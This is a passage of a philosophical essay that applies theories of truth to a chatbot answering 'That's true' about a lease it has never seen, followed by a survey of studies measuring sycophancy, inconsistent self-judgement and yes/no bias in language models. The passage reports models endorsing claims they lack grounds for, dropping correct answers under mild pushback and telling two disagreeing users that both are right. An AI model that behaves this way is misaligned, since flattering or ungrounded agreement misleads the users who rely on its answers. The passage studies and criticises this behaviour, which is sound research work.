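Some users feel they ought to be polite to a chatbot. Almotahari compares them to players who dislike hurting a dog in a video game, though they know there is no dog. The more serious difficulty is that respect doesn't always oblige the other party to return it. Almotahari accepts that an adult, acting as a caretaker, can have discursive respect for a small child who owes none in return. A model might likewise be disposed to get things right for a user who owes it nothing. Almotahari replies that talk with small children isn't normal conversation, because adults don't expect children to imply things in the usual way. But users do expect this of models, and someone who asks for confirmation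 and reads "That's true" will normally take it to imply that the model has some grounds for saying so.

Almotahari suggests that models may pass on knowledge as a clock does. People can learn the time from a clock, but it doesn't tell them the time in the sense that a friend does. This comparison is useful even to someone who rejects the argument from respect, because it draws attention to what the reply indicates. A clock is a good guide to the time because its hands move with the hours. The model's "That's true" varies with what the user has typed, so it mainly indicates something the user already knows, that they said the lease has no break clause.

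Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to make-believe. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded. Mallory thinks she may have been more like someone who cries at a play and doesn't want a colleague to watch.

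People can learn about the world from make-believe. Someone who pictures Italy as a boot can remember that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the foot. Mallory holds that users of a pocket calculator pretend to ask it questions, and can trust its "answers" because the marks it displays match the results of real sums. On this view, when a user reads the model's "That's true", a character in the make-believe has agreed about the lease, but no one has really asserted anything. What the user can learn depends on how the model works, and in this case nothing in the model matches the lease the way a calculator's display matches a sum.

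Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's view treats a chatbot as no closer to a real speaker than a calculator is. The view also fits some users better than others. Mallory accepts that people sometimes have false beliefs about chatbots, and a user who thinks the model has checked the lease isn't pretending. That user has been misled, and if no one has asserted anything, it is harder to say who is answerable for that.

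### Whether the company has made the claim

One candidate for the asserter is the company that built the model. Philip Nickel, whose view Williams and Bayne discuss, imagines a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for a bag of flour. The father is responsible for the request his daughter makes. If a model speaks for its developer in the same way, then the developer has asserted that the user's lease has no break clause, and people can sanction a company.

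But the father knew what he wanted, whereas nobody at the company has heard of the lease. Williams and Bayne point out that in ordinary conversations with a chatbot, no human speaker stands behind the particular reply. The company also couldn't justify the claim any better than the model could. If a user asked the company "How do you know?", it would give the same answer as the model, and the claim would still rest on the user's own authority.

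Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two ways of speaking for someone else, and neither fits this case well. In the first, a person reads out another's script, but nobody wrote the words "That's true" for the model to read. In the second, a spokesperson who is free to say what an organisation thinks makes assertions about its views, and needs whatever abilities assertion requires. The company also has no view about the user's lease for the model to report.

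An organisation can take responsibility for a model's claims by endorsing them. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses whatever the system produces. Similarly, a letting agency might put a chatbot on its website, give it the agency's leases, and tell tenants they can rely on its answers. If a tenant writes that the lease has no break clause and the chatbot answers "That's true," it seems fair to say that the agency has confirmed it. The agency has the lease and can justify the claim, and the tenant can complain to the agency or take it to court if the claim is false.

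The developer of a general-purpose assistant has made no such promise about leases it has never seen, but it can still be responsible for training a model that agrees with people without grounds. Similarly, a manufacturer that sells faulty thermometers has never told its customers the temperature, but it still owes them a refund.

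## Whether "true" brings a standard that the theory leaves out

Michael Dummett's 1959 paper "Truth" compares truth to winning at chess. A description of chess could list every final position that counts as a win for White without mentioning that players try to win. The list would sort finished games correctly, but someone who knew nothing else about chess would not understand what winning was. The equivalence schema likewise sorts claims into true and untrue, but it leaves out that speakers aim to say what is true, which Dummett considered part of the concept of truth. Philosophers at the time usually discussed truth as a contest between correspondence and coherence theories, and Klempner (2017), in *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'*, explains that Dummett saw this was not the most illuminating approach.

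The prosentential theory seems to leave this standard out too. Under the theory, the model's "That's true" means that the March lease has no break clause, but this doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong if the lease has one.

Defenders of the prosentential theory can answer that a theory of the word "true" need not explain why people make assertions, just as a theory of "not" need not mention that speakers aim at truth. Dummett's critics and supporters therefore disagree less about whether speakers have this aim than about whether it is part of the meaning of "true" or part of making any assertion, even one that doesn't use the word.

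### Wright's argument from the schema

Wright (1998), in *Truth*, tries to show that deflationists' own schema commits them to a separate standard of truth. The argument starts from the view that "true" is a word for endorsing claims. To endorse something is to recommend it as meeting a standard, as when a parent tells a child that the pistachio ice cream is "a nice one". Deflationists must then say which standard a claim meets when someone calls it true. In Wright's view, they can't answer "the standard of truth", because meeting that standard would be a genuine property of the claim. The only other candidate is warrant, or having good enough grounds.

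If that were right, calling a claim "not true" would mark it as lacking warrant. Wright uses the schema to show that it can't. The first step is to negate both sides of the schema:

*It is not true that p if and only if not-p.*

The second is to put *not-p* in place of *p* in the original:

*It is true that not-p if and only if not-p.*

Both left-hand sides are equivalent to *not-p*, so they are equivalent to each other:

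*It is not true that p exactly when it is true that not-p.*

Now replace "true" with "warranted":

*It is not warranted that p exactly when it is warranted that not-p.*

This last line is false whenever the evidence is neutral. Suppose the user asks whether the March lease has a break clause, without saying what they think, and the model has no access to the lease. The model then has no warrant for saying that the lease lacks one. If the line were correct, the model would therefore have warrant for saying that the lease has one, and its lack of access would be evidence of what the lease contains.

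When the user says that the lease has no break clause, that is slight evidence that it has none. But a user who wants confirmation needs more than their own word, and the model has no other evidence either way. Its "That's true" may then be correct without being warranted. A solicitor's assertion may be warranted but incorrect if the client's landlord has secretly swapped a page. Wright concludes that an assertion can succeed or fail in two ways, and that "true" marks the one that doesn't depend on the speaker's evidence.

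The two standards do seem to differ, but it is less clear that deflationists have to deny this. When someone says "It's raining," we expect her to have grounds for saying so. Yet "It's not raining" doesn't mean that she lacks grounds for thinking that it is, because the "not" applies only to what she says about the weather. Prosentential theorists can treat "That's not true" in the same way. Someone who says this in reply to "The lease has no break clause" is saying that the lease has one, and we expect her to have grounds for it. Prosentential theorists never have to replace "true" with "warranted", even if speakers should call a claim true only when they have warrant for it. Wright accepts in a footnote that using a word to commend something for having a property is different from using it to say that it has the property, and the argument seems to need the second. Brandom also rejects the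 argument's starting point, because nobody endorses a claim by saying "If that's true".

Ian Rumfitt offered deflationists another way out. They could recognise grounds for denying a claim, which Rumfitt calls anti-warrant, alongside grounds for asserting it. "That's not true" would then register anti-warrant. Since to deny a claim is to assert its negation, the troublesome equivalence would hold after all. Wright replies by negating both sides once more, which gives:

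*It is not anti-warranted that p exactly when it is anti-warranted that not-p.*

The model has no grounds for denying that the lease lacks a break clause. By this reasoning, it would have grounds for denying that the lease has one, so the original problem returns. But the reply has the same weakness as the argument, because it treats "not true" as a report that there are grounds for denial.

### A standard already present in plain claims

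A later version of the argument doesn't rely on endorsement. Wright (2001), in *Minimalism, Deflationism, Pragmatism, Pluralism*, asks how anyone understands the difference between two claims:

- The lease has no break clause.
- There is warrant for asserting that the lease has no break clause.

According to Wright, anyone with warrant for either claim has warrant for the other. If understanding a claim meant only knowing when one may assert it, the two claims would be the same. But the swapped page makes the second true and the first false. So to understand the first claim, a speaker has to know that it can fail for reasons unrelated to missing evidence.

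A deflationist might say that this kind of failure is no mystery, since the first claim fails just when the lease has a break clause. Wright objects that this answer presupposes the understanding that needs explaining. Deflationists read the equivalence schema from left to right, as a way of eliminating "true". Wright suggests reading it from right to left, so that the plain claim about the lease is subject to the standard of truth before anyone mentions truth.

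Brandom's test of putting each claim after "if" can distinguish the claim that the lease has no break clause from the claim that there is warrant for asserting this, without mentioning truth. What the user must pay depends on whether the lease has the clause, not on the warrant. The two claims therefore have different consequences, which on Brandom's theory is enough to give them different contents. Wright could ask why the rent depends on the lease rather than on the evidence about it, but the answer would concern how contracts work and would not involve truth.

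Whoever is right about this, the later argument is no longer about the word "true" in particular. If a standard of truth is already present in "Your March lease has no break clause," then a prosentence that inherits this content also inherits the standard. Prosentential theorists can accept this, but they would still need a theory of content to explain where the standard comes from.

### If "true" meant "supported by evidence"

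A simpler way to attribute the fault to the word "true" is to take "That's true" to mean "I have good evidence for that." On that reading, the model's reply would be a false claim about its own evidence, regardless of what was in the lease.

This view fails in the neutral case, where the model has no good evidence either way. If the user asks "Is it true that my lease has no break clause?", the view implies that the model should answer no. If the user then asks "So is it true that it has one?", the model should answer no again, for the same reason. Since the schema lets the user drop "it is true that" from both questions, the model has told the user that the lease neither lacks a break clause nor has one.

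Peirce's version of the epistemic theory handles the lease case better because it defines truth as what ideal inquirers would accept, and they would have the lease in front of them. But if the lease has no break clause, those inquirers would agree with the model, so its reply would be true. An epistemic theory can therefore make every ungrounded "That's true" false only if it defines truth by the speaker's own evidence, and that kind of theory conflicts with the schema.

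The ideal version also has trouble with some claims about evidence. Wright cites Alvin Plantinga's objection to theories on which a true claim is one that ideal thinkers would believe in ideal conditions. Suppose the user writes, "Nobody has all the evidence about my lease." That could easily be true, but inquirers with all the evidence would not believe it, so on such a theory it could never be true.

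### Speakers who see no fault in disagreement

*Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) gives the example of two people who agree to leave a 12 percent tip but disagree about how much that is. At least one of them has made a mistake or used a faulty phone. If one had merely preferred the red wine and the other the white, neither would have to be at fault.

In the 2003 paper "Truth as Convenient Friction", Huw Price imagines speakers who treat every difference of opinion like a difference in taste over wine. He calls them Mo'ans, short for "merely opinionated assertion". They criticise a speaker for saying something she doesn't believe, or for holding an opinion without grounds she herself considers adequate. But they lack our third standard, on which it is wrong to assert something that is not so, however sincere and careful the speaker. If one Mo'an works out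 the tip as £6 and another as £7, they note the difference and leave it there. Price thinks the third standard gives disagreement its friction, because it makes people feel that somebody has gone wrong and that they should find out who.

Mo'ans could use prosentences. When one of them says that the tip is £6, another could answer "That's true" to express the same opinion, much as a diner says "Same for me" to place the same order. They could also accept every instance of the equivalence schema. The prosentential theory might then fully account for their word "true", even though that word lacks something that seems central to ours.

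Price rejects deflationism because it leaves out the standard that people base on truth, but he doesn't conclude that truth must be a substantial property. *Answering the conceptual challenge* (Armour-Garb and Woodbridge, 2023) describes him as thinking that people made up the property of truth, but that the standard is real because they hold each other to it.

It is doubtful, though, that the word "true" is what the Mo'ans are missing. Two children can quarrel using only "It is!" and "It isn't!", and each plainly thinks the other is wrong. Mo'ans would not have this quarrel even if we taught them our word. It is also a little unclear whether their claims could have the same contents as ours. On Brandom's theory, part of the meaning of "The tip is £6" is that it rules out "The tip is £7." Price could say that each Mo'an avoids holding both opinions at once but doesn't care what anyone else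 thinks. That might be possible for a short time, but it is harder to imagine children learning arithmetic from adults who never tell them that they have got a sum wrong.

Price takes speakers to use "true" and "false" to approve and disapprove of what others assert. *Truth's dialectical role* (2024) offers an alternative based on Brandom's account of assertion, on which speakers use the words to acknowledge or refuse to acknowledge someone's authority. It argues that this alternative doesn't support Price's case against deflationism. The alternative also fits the lease example. When the user is only telling the model about the lease, "That's true" can reasonably acknowledge that the user is in a position to know, but this doesn't help a user who wanted to know whether they had remembered correctly.

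### A model that gives way

Suppose a model correctly calculates that 12 percent of £50 is £6. The user writes, "I make it £7," and the model answers, "You're right, I apologise for the mistake." Models do sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure this mild, and the reply may sound like a Mo'an's.

A Mo'an lets the disagreement stand and keeps her opinion, whereas the model ends it by adopting the user's opinion and even apologises for a mistake, which no Mo'an would have any reason to do. The disagreement doesn't lead either of them to redo the sum. The Mo'an is better placed in one respect, since she needs grounds of her own before she changes her mind.

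Giving way about the lease is different, because the user was the model's only source and may have checked since. So we can't tell whether a model treats disagreement as a sign of error just from how easily it gives way. We would also need to know whether it gives way less easily when it has its own evidence, as it has for the tip.

A model resembles the Mo'ans more closely across separate conversations. The tenant tells it that the lease has no break clause, and it answers "That's true." Later the landlord tells it that the same lease has one, and it again answers "That's true." By the schema, one of these replies must be wrong. A solicitor who had given both answers would have to explain herself once the two clients spoke to each other. The model's second conversation may contain nothing from the first, in which case the conflict affects neither reply.

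### Text produced without concern for truth

The moral philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, but a student who bluffs through an essay on a book she hasn't read doesn't, though some of her sentences may be true by luck. The solicitor who says "That's true" to get the client off the phone is a bullshitter in this sense.

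Some philosophers argue that chatbots are bullshitters too. They distinguish hard bullshit, which is intended to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that chatbots produce the soft kind whether or not they have intentions. If a chatbot has no intentions, it does not intend to say what is true. If it has intentions, they must match what it was built to do, which is to produce text that reads as though a person wrote it. They accept that a chatbot will be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often the most likely ones, but point out that good bullshit usually contains some truth. They also dislike calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations", because that suggests a breakdown in a process that normally perceives the world, whereas the same process produces both its errors and its correct answers.

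This fits the lease reply very well, since the model is just as likely to give it if the user has misremembered, but it is less convincing as a claim about everything a chatbot produces. The first half of the argument would also apply to a talking clock, which produces sentences and has no intentions, yet hardly anyone would call "It is ten past four" bullshit. The obvious difference is that the clock's makers built it to get the time right. If so, what matters is what a device's outputs are for. On Butlin and Viebahn's account, that depends on training, so it can differ from one kind of reply to another. The charge of indifference may be fair when a model agrees about a lease but unfair when the same model produces a proof, if developers rewarded its proofs only when they passed a computer check.

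Defenders of the charge can say that even a model that is good at proofs doesn't care whether its proofs are correct. That may be so, but the standard of truth may not require anyone to care. A father who tries to lose to his daughter at chess has still lost when she checkmates him. Dummett's comparison requires that players in general aim to win, not that every player does in every game. Similarly, the model's reply about the lease is incorrect if the lease has a break clause, even if nothing in the model aimed at a correct answer.

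### Stating the standard without a property of truth

Deflationists can state the standard for a single claim without using "true". If someone asserts that the lease has no break clause when it has one, that assertion is open to criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who has good evidence that snow is green and says so. There is still something wrong with her assertion, because snow is not green. To state the standard for every claim at once, we have to generalise:

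*∀p (if someone asserts that p, and not-p, then that assertion is open to criticism)*

Deflationists think people need the word "true" for generalizations such as "People shouldn't assert what isn't true." In the fragment of English that Grover and colleagues describe, this becomes "For every proposition, if someone asserts that it is true, and it-is-not-true-that it is true, then that assertion is open to criticism." A prosententialist can therefore state the standard that the theory supposedly leaves out.

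Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, starts from the idea that each proposition specifies its own condition for being true. He replies to Wright that "true" in a norm of truth serves only its usual purpose of generalising. Hartry Field agrees with Wright that the norm goes beyond warrant. Bar-On and Simmons explain in *Deflationism* that Field treats the norm as shorthand for an endless list of norms, one for each claim. Field sees no difficulty in people wanting their beliefs to be true in this thin sense, or badgering one another to want the same.

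Wright thinks this still concedes a property. If each claim really meets or fails the standard, then meeting it is a real feature of the claim. Simon Blackburn had already raised the familiar deflationist objection that different claims are true for reasons that have nothing in common. Wright replies that the same could be said of being twice as old as one's oldest child. Whether each parent meets that condition depends on a different child's age, yet it is clearly one property.

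The comparison is a good one, but it seems to help the deflationist. We can say exactly what these parents have in common by generalising over children, and nobody supposes that the property has a hidden nature. Ramsey's method does the same for truth. A claim is true if and only if, for some *p*, it says that *p*, and *p*. This is the thin kind of property that Horwich was always willing to accept. Wright (1996) reports Horwich's complaint that the argument rests on a non sequitur and in any case wouldn't affect a deflationist who doesn't deny that truth is a property. *Minimalism deflated* (Weiss, 2009) accepts the details of Wright's argument and reaches a similar verdict. On that view, truth is independent of warrant but not substantial, and only a substantial truth would be a problem for deflationists.

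Prosentential theorists have slightly less room than Horwich to accommodate the general norm, because they say that "is true" doesn't describe anything. But they can accept that some assertions are open to criticism under the norm, and that being open to criticism is a property. They need only deny that "That's true" ascribes this property or its opposite to an assertion.

### Explaining assertion without truth

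Some critics argue that nobody can explain what an assertion is without already having the concept of truth, because to assert something is to present it as true. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge offer deflationists three strategies for replying.

The first is to treat assertion as basic, so that it can't be explained in other terms. Presenting something as true would then be a mark by which we recognise assertions, but not what makes them assertions, just as being a featherless biped is a mark of human beings but not what makes them human. We can describe this mark without the word "true" by saying that people who assert something present the world as one in which things are a certain way. This wording also covers assertions about things that don't exist. Someone who asserted that Vulcan was a planet could not have presented Vulcan as a planet, because there is no Vulcan, but could still present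 the world as one in which Vulcan was a planet.

The second strategy explains assertion without appealing to truth. One option is Brandom's account, on which people who assert something take on a duty to justify it. Another is Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows. Although nobody can know what is false, this rule need not bring truth back in, because Williamson treats knowledge as basic and doesn't define it as a kind of true belief.

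The third accepts that to assert is to present as true and, like the first, rewrites "as true" in terms of how the world is. Armour-Garb and Woodbridge suggest that talk of a property of truth could be a useful pretence. The concept of truth might be like the concept of magic, which has a large role in some stories but doesn't explain anything real.

The second strategy best explains what is wrong with the model's reply about the lease. By Williamson's rule, the model should not have said either "That's true" or "Your March lease has no break clause", because it doesn't know what is in the lease. The rule also explains why the reply is faulty even if it turns out to be right, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. The first strategy can't explain this by itself, because it doesn't cover when an assertion is proper. The third has difficulty with the actor from the play about a tenant, whose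 line also seems to present things as being a certain way. Its defenders would need to explain, without using "true", why the actor isn't presenting the real world that way.

### Which standard the lease reply fails

Suppose the lease has no break clause. The model's reply then meets the standard that Wright associates with "true", and the user can complain only that the model had no grounds for it. But Wright's argument separates having grounds from being true. So if the argument works, it counts against the view that the meaning of "true" explains what is wrong with a lucky "That's true". If the lease does have a break clause, the reply fails both standards, and so would the plain sentence "Your March lease has no break clause."

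Price's objection holds up better. The prosentential theory could be just as correct about the Mo'ans' word as it is about ours, so it can't explain why we take a disagreement about a lease to show that someone is mistaken. That takes a theory of assertion. Brandom has one, on which a speaker must justify a challenged claim or give it up, but Grover and colleagues' theory of "true" doesn't include one. On their theory alone, a model that answered "That's true" to both the tenant and the landlord would have said two incompatible things about the lease, but the theory doesn't explain why the tenant or the landlord should mind.

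## Whether models treat a claim and "that is true" as the same

Suppose a user says, "My March lease has no break clause." On the prosentential theory, the reply "That's true" has the same content as "Your March lease has no break clause," so a sincere speaker should be as ready to give one reply as the other. Researchers can check whether this holds for language models by comparing how often a model makes a claim itself with how often it endorses the claim when a user makes it.

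### The equivalence test

Let *a* be the share of runs in which a model makes a claim in answer to a neutral question, and *e* the share in which it endorses the same claim after a user has made it. Then:

*gap = e − a*

A model that endorsed exactly the claims it would make unprompted would have a gap of zero for every claim. But the user's opinion is introduced between the two measurements, so a third measurement helps. The numbers in this table are invented.

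| What the user writes | Model's reply | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| "Does my March lease have a break clause?" | "No, it has none" | 10 |
| "I think my March lease has no break clause. Does it have one?" | "No, it has none" | 70 |
| "I think my March lease has no break clause. Is that true?" | "Yes, that's true" | 90 |

The gap between 90% and 10% is 80 percentage points. Sixty of those points appear when the user gives an opinion, before anyone has used the word "true". Some of this rise is reasonable, because what a tenant says about a lease is evidence about it. The other 20 points come from a change in wording with no new evidence, so only they could be evidence about "true".

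Even those 20 points could have other causes. One is politeness. A solicitor who says "That's true" to get a client off the phone would never have made the claim unprompted, but still means by "true" what everyone else means. Another is poor calibration. If a model's readiness to say something doesn't match how likely it is, a small change of wording can change the answer. The third is that the model uses "true" differently, perhaps to mean "you have good reason to say so". Only this third cause would count against the theory as a description of models, and the theory could still be right about English speakers.

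A gap alone can't show which of these is responsible, but follow-up questions might. Suppose the model has said "That's true" and the user asks, "So I can't use a break clause to leave early?" If the model replies that there may well be one, its agreement was probably only polite. If it also treats "It's true that the lease has no break clause, but it may have one" as sensible when there is nobody to please, it probably uses "true" differently.

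### Models judging their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false, it answered "False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) measured how often models judge their own answers to be correct. The test doesn't involve a user's opinion, because the claim comes from the model.

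A model that approved everything would always agree with itself, so Li and colleagues made approval the wrong response in some cases. In the arithmetic task, they had the model write one correct and one incorrect answer, then checked whether it could tell which was which. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time across the tasks, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Later models are still inconsistent. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then had to answer it. Some models rewrote the question correctly but then chose another option. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, models averaged 0.89 when judging their own example of a concept, but 0.60 on a test that asked them to list true examples.

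The more consistent models also repeated more of the medical mistakes that physicians had identified in earlier models' answers. A model can therefore do well on the equivalence test by consistently affirming its errors.

Some gaps involve no inconsistency. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model may be unlikely to produce an answer that it would judge correct. If someone asks for a prime number, a model might almost never say 89, but it should always agree that 89 is prime. The equivalence test therefore works best on questions with a single right answer.

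In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked models questions of this kind about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked models to state each fact, and also to judge a correct value and an altered one. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time when asked for it. When shown a score to judge, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and a wrong one 12% of the time.

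The rise from 50% to 80% is easy to explain, since people also recognise names they can't recall. Accepting two different scores for the same game is harder to excuse. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about a score and Alice is right. GPT 5.4 would agree with only Alice about 70% of the time and with only Bob 2.4% of the time, but about 10% of the time it would tell both that they were right.

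They got a similar result by training smaller models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then on a version with a different cure. The models gave only the new cure when asked what the cure was, but confirmed both when asked about each one separately.

This is perhaps the best evidence in these studies that models use words like "correct" differently from us, since "correct" might mean only that they had come across a claim before. But poor calibration could also explain it. The second round of training taught the models a new answer but not that the old one was wrong, so it did little to stop them from confirming the old one. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether a model that had confirmed both cures would also accept that the disease had two cures.

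### Claims a model could not know

Few people write about old lottery draws, so models often can't know the winning numbers. When Davidson and colleagues asked for them, several models sometimes declined to answer, and GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model they tested, declined most of the time. But no model declined to say whether a given set of numbers was right. Across all three subjects, GPT 5.4 Nano almost never supplied a correct answer. With more reasoning, it accepted 69% of the correct values but also failed to reject 83% of the wrong ones.

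Two pieces of reasoning from Gemini 3.1 Pro show how this can happen. In one, about a draw on 6 August 2002, the model noted that it had no database to check, but accepted the numbers after reasoning that statements in prompts like this one often match the real records. In the other, it reasoned that someone had probably made the numbers up to test it. In both cases, the model treated the presence of the claim in the prompt as evidence, which an open question would not have provided. A gap can therefore rest on evidence, even if weak, when no user has expressed an opinion.

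A study of endorsement in cases like the lease has to give the model a "don't know" option. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) has models answer "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", both with and without a false belief from the user. Comparing the two conditions can separate models that switch from a correct answer to the user's false one from models that switch to it from "Uncertain". The second group is closer to the lease case, although these are factual questions whose answers somebody could look up.

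*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a set of questions whose answers exist but are unavailable to the model. They cover invented entities, recent events, obscure facts, and values that a supplied document leaves out. A value missing from a document is much like a lease the model hasn't seen. However, the model has to supply the value in these questions, whereas a test of endorsement would need a user to state it first.

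The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess with a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers a model gives divided by the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly. In late-2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate, since the small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers, at 79%.

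These figures measure guessing, not agreement, because no user states a claim for the model to endorse. One can't be used to estimate the other. GPT 5.4 Nano, for example, usually declined to guess the lottery numbers but was willing to judge any numbers it was given.

A model's statements about what it knows can understate or overstate its knowledge. According to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76% of one set of questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the facts. Two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% but got only 36% to 37% right, when guessing would have given 27%. So even if a model's "That's true" meant "I know that", users would still need to check whether it knew.

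### Leanings toward "yes" and "no"

In the invented example, replacing "Does it have one?" with "Is that true?" also changed the answer that signals agreement from "No" to "Yes". A model biased toward either word would show a gap even if it treated the two questions as equivalent.

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with survey questions regardless of content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested models for the same tendency in English, German and Polish. The models instead tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

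A model can lean toward "yes" or "no" for several reasons. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma, and also whether they opposed it. Huang varied which answer came first and, in some versions, replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.91 toward "no", where 1 is the strongest possible bias. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and its place in the list accounted for 0.21.

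GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference between "yes" and "no". But with neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 toward whichever label affirmed the question, so it tended to affirm both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. Such a tendency would raise the rate of "That's true" regardless of the claim, but it wouldn't be deference, because no user had given an opinion.

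One extra word can make a model more likely to agree. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compared a neutral question about which of two names to give a cat with "Luna is the better choice, right?" A tentative tag at the end of the sentence raised agreement above the neutral version in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average, while newer models often resisted a confident tag. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which covers 106 models, also finds that agreement depends on how sure the user sounds.

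If models treated the user's opinion as evidence, we might expect them to agree more with confident users, since people are usually more confident about things they know. Agreeing more with hesitant users looks more like politeness toward them, or suspicion of insistent ones. But a tentative tag also weakens the claim, which makes it easier to accept. For a choice such as a cat's name, the user liking "Luna" is a good reason to choose it.

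### When the user says "I believe"

Users often put "I believe" or "I think" in front of a claim. If someone writes "I believe my lease has no break clause" and the model answers "That's true", the reply normally means that the lease has no break clause. In principle, "that" could instead have the user's whole sentence as its antecedent, and the reply would then mean only that the user has this belief.

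*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun et al., 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of tests that separates belief in a claim from the claim itself. One test has the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always "yes", but models were more likely to answer "no" when X was false.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, repeated this test on ten open-weight models with 18 expressions in place of "I believe". They used 500 true statements and 500 false ones. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 points higher for true statements than for false ones. The difference was 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

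The models' written reasoning suggests why. In about 43% of sampled replies, the model checked whether X was true, although the question was only whether the user believed it. When X was false, these replies were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". The models could therefore do the task, but had often answered whether X was true instead.

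This mistake is almost the reverse of sycophancy, since a purely sycophantic model would say yes. It also fits the prosentential theory quite well. The models moved straight from the user's sentence to its claim about the world, which is what a speaker has to do to find the content of "That's true". Nguyen and Salim didn't test the largest commercial models, which may make the mistake less often.

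### Changes of answer under pushback

In pushback tests, the model answers a question first, the user objects, and researchers check whether the model changes its answer. Many models now respond to the objection with "You're right", which endorses the user's claim and withdraws their own.

Fanous and colleagues' SycEval (2025) is an influential test of this kind, with questions from mathematics and medicine. According to *FIGS* (2026), its objections come in four strengths. The first simply contradicts the model, and the others add a claim of expertise, then a justification, then an invented citation. SycEval calls a change from right to wrong "regressive" and one from wrong to right "progressive", and counts both as sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval found an overall sycophancy rate of about 58%, and that most of the changes were progressive.

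A model that corrects a mistake after a user objects may still be sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which uses the same protocol, explains that another model makes up the arguments for the user's answer, even when that answer is right. A model that accepts such an argument is right by luck, while one that checks its work and finds the mistake has done what it should. The overall rate doesn't distinguish the two.

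*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes SYCON-Bench, which keeps up the pressure for longer, in 500 five-turn conversations. It measures how soon a model gives way and how many times it changes sides. A model that changes sides twice returns to its original position, so a test that compared only its first and last answers would miss both changes.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure. On questions about whether an action was wrong, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. When the user mildly questioned the answer without stating an opinion, the difference was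 only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, which ones gave way to an opinion barely predicted which would give way to a challenge.

They also used arithmetic problems, where it is possible to tell who is right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when users objected. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil objections, where most of the replies with visible work reached the correct conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, changed its answer 98% of the time when it showed no work after a fairly confident objection.

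At least on these problems, Sonnet 4.6 responded to disagreement as Price expects people to, by checking who was wrong. Haiku 4.5 was more like the model that gave way about the £6 tip. But this needn't mean that Haiku 4.5 uses "true" differently, since it was just as willing to state the user's answer in its own words.

### How much agreement evidence can explain

A model that is unsure of an answer has more reason to accept someone else's. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked models each question many times and counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then suggested a new, incorrect option and asked whether the model would switch. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when it was certain and 21.9% when it wasn't. On medical diagnosis, the rates were much closer, at 16.6% and 18.1%.

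So uncertainty explains only some of the agreement. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency doesn't prove that it has good reason to resist. For the lease, a well-calibrated model would be very uncertain before the user spoke, so we should expect it to move a long way toward the user's claim.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model should change its probability estimate in response to an opinion. They asked for the estimate in three versions of a prompt: one with no opinion, one with an unnamed person's opinion, and one with the same opinion attributed to the user. If the estimate shifts more for the user than for the other person, they treat the extra shift as sycophantic. They also used Bayes' theorem to calculate what each model's other estimates implied. Sycophancy often increased the error relative to that result,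 though it could accidentally reduce the error in models that otherwise shifted too little.

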